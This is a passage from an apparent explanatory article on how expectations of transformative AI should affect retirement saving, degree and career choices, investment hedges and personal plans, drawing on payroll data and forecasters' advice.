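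For this worker, the arrival date matters less than what happens afterwards. If she were certain that AI would arrive before she retired, her saving would fall only from 37 to 33. If she thought money would matter in just a tenth of transformed futures, it would fall to 21. Arguments about timelines get far more attention than arguments about whether people will still need money, but the second question seems to matter more for retirement.

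### What changes the answer

Most people save much less than half their income, partly because few are retired for as long as they work. With 40 years of work and 20 of retirement, the formula gives savings rates of 33, 20 and 9 percent for the three chances in the table.

Other income has a larger effect. The last column of the table adds a state pension worth 20, paid in every outcome where savings would matter. With the pension, halving the chance halves the worker's saving, and at 20% she should save nothing. An old retirement account worth 20 would have the same effect. Someone in Soares's position could therefore be right to stop contributing if he had already saved enough and thought it very unlikely that he would need more. A 25-year-old with no savings who copied him would be taking a much bigger risk.

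The formula also depends on how strongly the worker wants to avoid poverty. Growiec and Prettner set this aversion at 1.5 for their planner, whereas logarithmic utility implies 1. With 1.5, the worker would save 39 if the chance is 50% and 25 if it is 20%. People who fear a poor old age more should therefore respond less to forecasts about AI.

Fast growth does not change how much a worker with logarithmic utility and no other income would save. If investments doubled in value, each pound saved would buy twice as much, but the worker would also need to save fewer pounds, and these two effects cancel.

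Saving is also easier to reverse than spending. A worker who saves too much in 2027 can spend the money in 2030, but one who has already spent it has to start saving again. The type of account matters, however, because American workers who take money out of a 401(k) early usually pay a 10% penalty on top of income tax. Someone who thinks she may need her savings within a few years has a reason to keep part of them in an account that allows withdrawals without a penalty.

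Denkenberger makes an exception for employers who match contributions. If an employer adds a dollar for every dollar a worker pays in, and she keeps the match when she leaves, she would still gain money after paying the penalty. Taking the match is close to a low-regret action for anyone who can spare the money.

### If wages fall before retirement

Denkenberger's other exception is for people who expect AI to take over their job soon. Suppose a worker earns 100 a year, has 30 years of work ahead and 15 years of retirement, and wants to spend the same amount every year. Ignoring interest, she should spend 67 a year and save 33. If her wages will stop after 15 years, she will earn half as much in total, so she should spend 33 a year and save 67. If she doesn't foresee the loss and saves only 33 a year, she will have 17 a year for the remaining 30 years.

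A worker who thinks this has some chance of happening should save an amount between 33 and 67, even if she thinks transformative AI will probably arrive before she retires. Early arrival can therefore be a reason to save more. Denkenberger suspects that being able to change direction quickly would be worth more than the savings, but savings make it easier to change direction, because someone with a year's expenses in the bank can take longer to find a new job.

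Wealth might even determine who benefits from AI. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which automation redirects workers' income to whoever controls the AI systems, and each household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth at the time of the invention. Before the invention, households therefore have a reason to build up wealth, and interest rates rise substantially. The result depends on AI labour going to those who are already wealthy. If governments taxed AI companies and shared the proceeds equally, the incentive would largely disappear.

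Shares in AI companies should gain value in the same futures in which wages fall, so they give households some protection. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) explains why that protection is only partial. Much of the ownership of AI is in private stakes that ordinary households can't buy, so gains on public shares wouldn't make up for everything they lose. Demand for this protection also pushes up the price of the shares. Anthropic's planned stock market listing would let households buy shares in one more company, but the price would already reflect other investors' hopes and fears about AI.

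One commenter on Denkenberger's post, a computer science student, thinks the market has not priced in early AGI and expects thousandfold returns. Denkenberger replied that some diversification may be prudent, which is too mild given how much the student would lose if he were wrong. A modest holding of AI shares is a hedge, because it is likely to do badly mainly in futures where AI disappoints and he keeps his job. But if he puts everything into AI shares and also works for an AI company, he could lose both his savings and his salary in one bad year for the industry.

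In November 2026 a user named Annapurna asked the readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people expect AI soon, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* Both people who replied to Annapurna (2026) were against stopping. One was being more careful with money because he expected strange times, and said that someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20%. Two replies are too few to show what the forum's readers think, but his reasoning is consistent with the formula.

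### What has happened to entry-level jobs

The best evidence on young workers comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026, at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could affect.

Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Older workers had no comparable gap.

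Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google instead blamed the gap on higher interest rates, and that others blamed overhiring by technology companies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening well after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. It is also concentrated in work where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them, which would be unexpected if interest rates were the cause.

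The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data. I would tell someone choosing a career that entry-level hiring in exposed jobs has weakened and that AI is a plausible cause, but that nobody knows how much of the change it explains.

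The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. A 24-year-old already working in an exposed occupation may be safer than the headlines suggest, but resigning has become riskier because she would have to get hired again. The study also found that employment grew among experienced workers in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice, while it fell among young workers in occupations that depend on textbook knowledge. Students can gain practical knowledge before graduating through placements and supervised work.

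### Finishing, pausing or leaving a degree

Alice Blair, who enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023, left because she feared AI might kill her before she could graduate. Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* quotes her as expecting human extinction in "a large majority of the scenarios". Few students seem to have followed her. Videos of students dropping out spread widely on TikTok in 2026, but Wise (2026) reports in *Is College Dropout TikTok Telling the Truth About Gen Z?* that Gen Z isn't dropping out more than earlier generations did.

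Extinction would make a degree worthless, along with the wages a student could earn by leaving. Fear of extinction is therefore a reason to leave only if the student has a better use for the time, such as work that makes extinction less likely or a life she would enjoy more.

For a student who mainly wants better pay, the case for finishing a degree depends heavily on how much of the course is left. Suppose she could earn £25,000 a year now or £33,000 with a degree, and fees are £10,000 a year. Each remaining year of study costs her £35,000 in fees and lost wages. She would break even about 5.4 years from now if she has one year left, and about 16 years from now if she has three. If transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving within 12 years, with a constant hazard rate, the chance that it arrives before she breaks even is 27% in the first case and 61% in the second.

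If the early forecasters are right that AI has a 90% chance of arriving within five years, even the final year of the degree would probably not pay for itself. But this calculation assumes the degree becomes worthless the day AI arrives, which understates its value where employers or the law still require one. It also leaves out friends, enjoyment and anything she learns for its own sake.

A student with a good reason to go can often take leave instead of dropping out. Both free up the year, but leave lets her return if the work disappoints or forecasts shift to a later arrival date. She should first check that the university will hold her place and her funding, and then set a date for deciding whether to go back. Dropping out makes sense mainly when leave isn't available or the opportunity is exceptional and can't be postponed.

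### Retraining and changing jobs

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, doubts that a student who could become a consultant should train as a plumber instead. In a May 2026 interview, he pointed out that white-collar jobs still pay much more, so it could be a long time before the wages crossed. For example, if an office job paid 60 and plumbing paid 40, and office wages fell 3% a year while plumbers' wages rose 3%, the two would meet after nearly seven years. The plumber would then need several more years to make up for the lower pay before that point. Todd would rather the student looked for office work that is harder to automate, such as work that depends on management or social skills. He thinks AI strengthens the case for a trade for someone who was already undecided between that and college.

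He also warns against assuming that a job disappears once AI can do part of it. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images. If AI halved that time, each radiologist could do about 20% more work, and hospitals might well want more of them. Cash machines halved the staff needed in each bank branch, but branches became cheaper to open, and the total number of tellers rose for 20 years before online banking reduced it.

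Retraining is less risky when it is short. A six-month course that makes someone better at her present job can pay for itself before the job changes. A four-year course for an occupation that looks safe today is riskier, because robots may be able to do the work by the time she qualifies. Todd describes his own approach as "riding the wave" of whatever is most valuable at the time, without looking for a permanent solution.

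Some people want to change career to work on the risks of AI. Todd thinks many can do this in months, even without a technical background, because organisations in the field also need managers, accountants, writers and people who understand government. He suggests reading the essential material, taking a short course, asking people at those organisations how to help, completing a small project to show employers, and applying widely.

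The order of steps in a career change matters because the early ones take little time and help a person decide whether to continue. A nurse who spends ten evenings on a course and finds that she dislikes the subject has lost only those evenings. If she likes it, she can do a project and apply for jobs while she still has her own. Resigning before she has an offer is risky and has little benefit unless her present job leaves her no time to try anything else.

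How long someone should prepare also depends on what they can already do. Todd considers scenarios ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argues that not everyone needs to bet on the earliest. A senior official has influence to use now, while a new graduate may do more good by building skills first, if those skills are valuable enough to pass the break-even for slow projects. Todd has an interest in this advice, since he was promoting a careers book and his organisation, 80,000 Hours, exists to steer people into such work. When it shifted its own focus towards AGI, however, 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it was "taking a bet" that might not pay off.

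### Sorting the personal advice

Lists of ways to prepare for AGI have become common. In *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, Todd recommends large savings, long-term fixed-rate debt, and citizenship of a country likely to control the wealth from AI. A Future of Life Institute podcast also recommends resilience and care about sources of information. Other writers recommend everything from offline backups to postponing parenthood. These measures differ greatly in their downsides if AGI arrives late.

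| Advice | Kind | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Keep offline copies of irreplaceable files | Low-regret | A drive is cheap, and ordinary faults destroy files too |
| Avoid motorcycles and heavy drinking | Low-regret for most people | Injuries are bad in every scenario, and better medicine could mean more years to lose |
| Keep up friendships and professional contacts | Low-regret | They help with illness, loneliness and finding work |
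| Save extra in case wages fall | Hedge | The money is still there if wages hold up |
| Hold some AI shares in a mixed portfolio | Hedge | They may gain when AI displaces workers |
| Put a whole pension into AI shares | Bet | A late arrival could destroy much of it |
| Borrow at a fixed rate to invest | Bet | Repayments continue if wages or investments fall |
| Delay having children until fertility medicine improves | Bet | Nobody can recover the lost years if it doesn't |

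Taking out a fixed-rate mortgage to invest in an AI boom is riskier than it looks. High investment returns could make the loan easy to repay, but AI could also take the borrower's job before she gained from the boom, and she would owe the same monthly payment with no salary. Someone who is buying a home anyway may reasonably prefer a fixed rate, but that is not in itself a reason to borrow more to invest.

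Whether a second citizenship is worth seeking depends on the person. Someone who can claim one through a grandparent may get a useful hedge for a few hundred pounds. But a person who would have to emigrate, leave her family and restart her career would be giving up much more to prepare for one particular future, in which a few countries hold the wealth and share it only with their citizens.

The advice to delay having children is the hardest to reverse once followed. Its supporters argue that having a baby after 40 will be routine by the 2030s, so people needn't settle for the wrong partner out of fear. Avoiding the wrong marriage is sensible with or without AI, but a 36-year-old who wants children and waits for a treatment that doesn't yet exist may lose the chance altogether if it comes too late, even if transformative AI has arrived.

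A written plan can be added to any of these. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How to Draft a Low-Cost AGI-Proof Plan* recommends drafting one in advance and deciding later whether to carry it out. It advises against cashing out all one's savings, for example, on the strength of a prediction alone. In her plan, the clerk might list which bills she would cut, whom she would call about work and how long her savings would last. She could write it in an afternoon, and it would be just as useful if she lost her job for some ordinary reason.

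### Experiences that can't wait

A popular argument is that people should take their dream holiday now. If AI goes well, everyone will be so rich that the money saved by staying at home will hardly matter. If it goes badly, they may not get another chance to go.

Denkenberger objects that if AI goes well, the same trip will be cheaper and easier later, so there is no hurry. He would rather people gave the money to causes where it can still make a difference. One reply to Annapurna similarly argues that rushing through a list of lifetime ambitions makes sense only if superintelligence will take one of those opportunities away.

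The prospect of transformative technology is only a small reason to take most holidays sooner. Rome will probably still be there in 2040 unless there is a catastrophe, so for a trip that could wait, the extra reason to go now is roughly the chance of a catastrophe before then. If that chance is 10%, postponing the trip until 2040 reduces its expected value by a tenth. That might settle a close decision, but it wouldn't justify an expensive loan.

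Other experiences are available only for a limited time, whatever happens to AI. A child is four for only one year, and a grandmother of 90 has roughly a one in seven chance of dying within the next twelve months. Even if better medicine arrives early, it might be too late for her, and if it arrives late, it won't change her odds. Visiting her more often takes a few train fares and some weekends, and people can decide that it is worth it without a forecast.

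The saving formula already allows for some of this spending. A worker who lowers her estimate of the chance that savings will matter from 100% to 50% spends 67 instead of 50 while she is working. She can use the extra 17 for the visits, the holiday or a donation, and she still has 33 saved in case she needs money in 2060.
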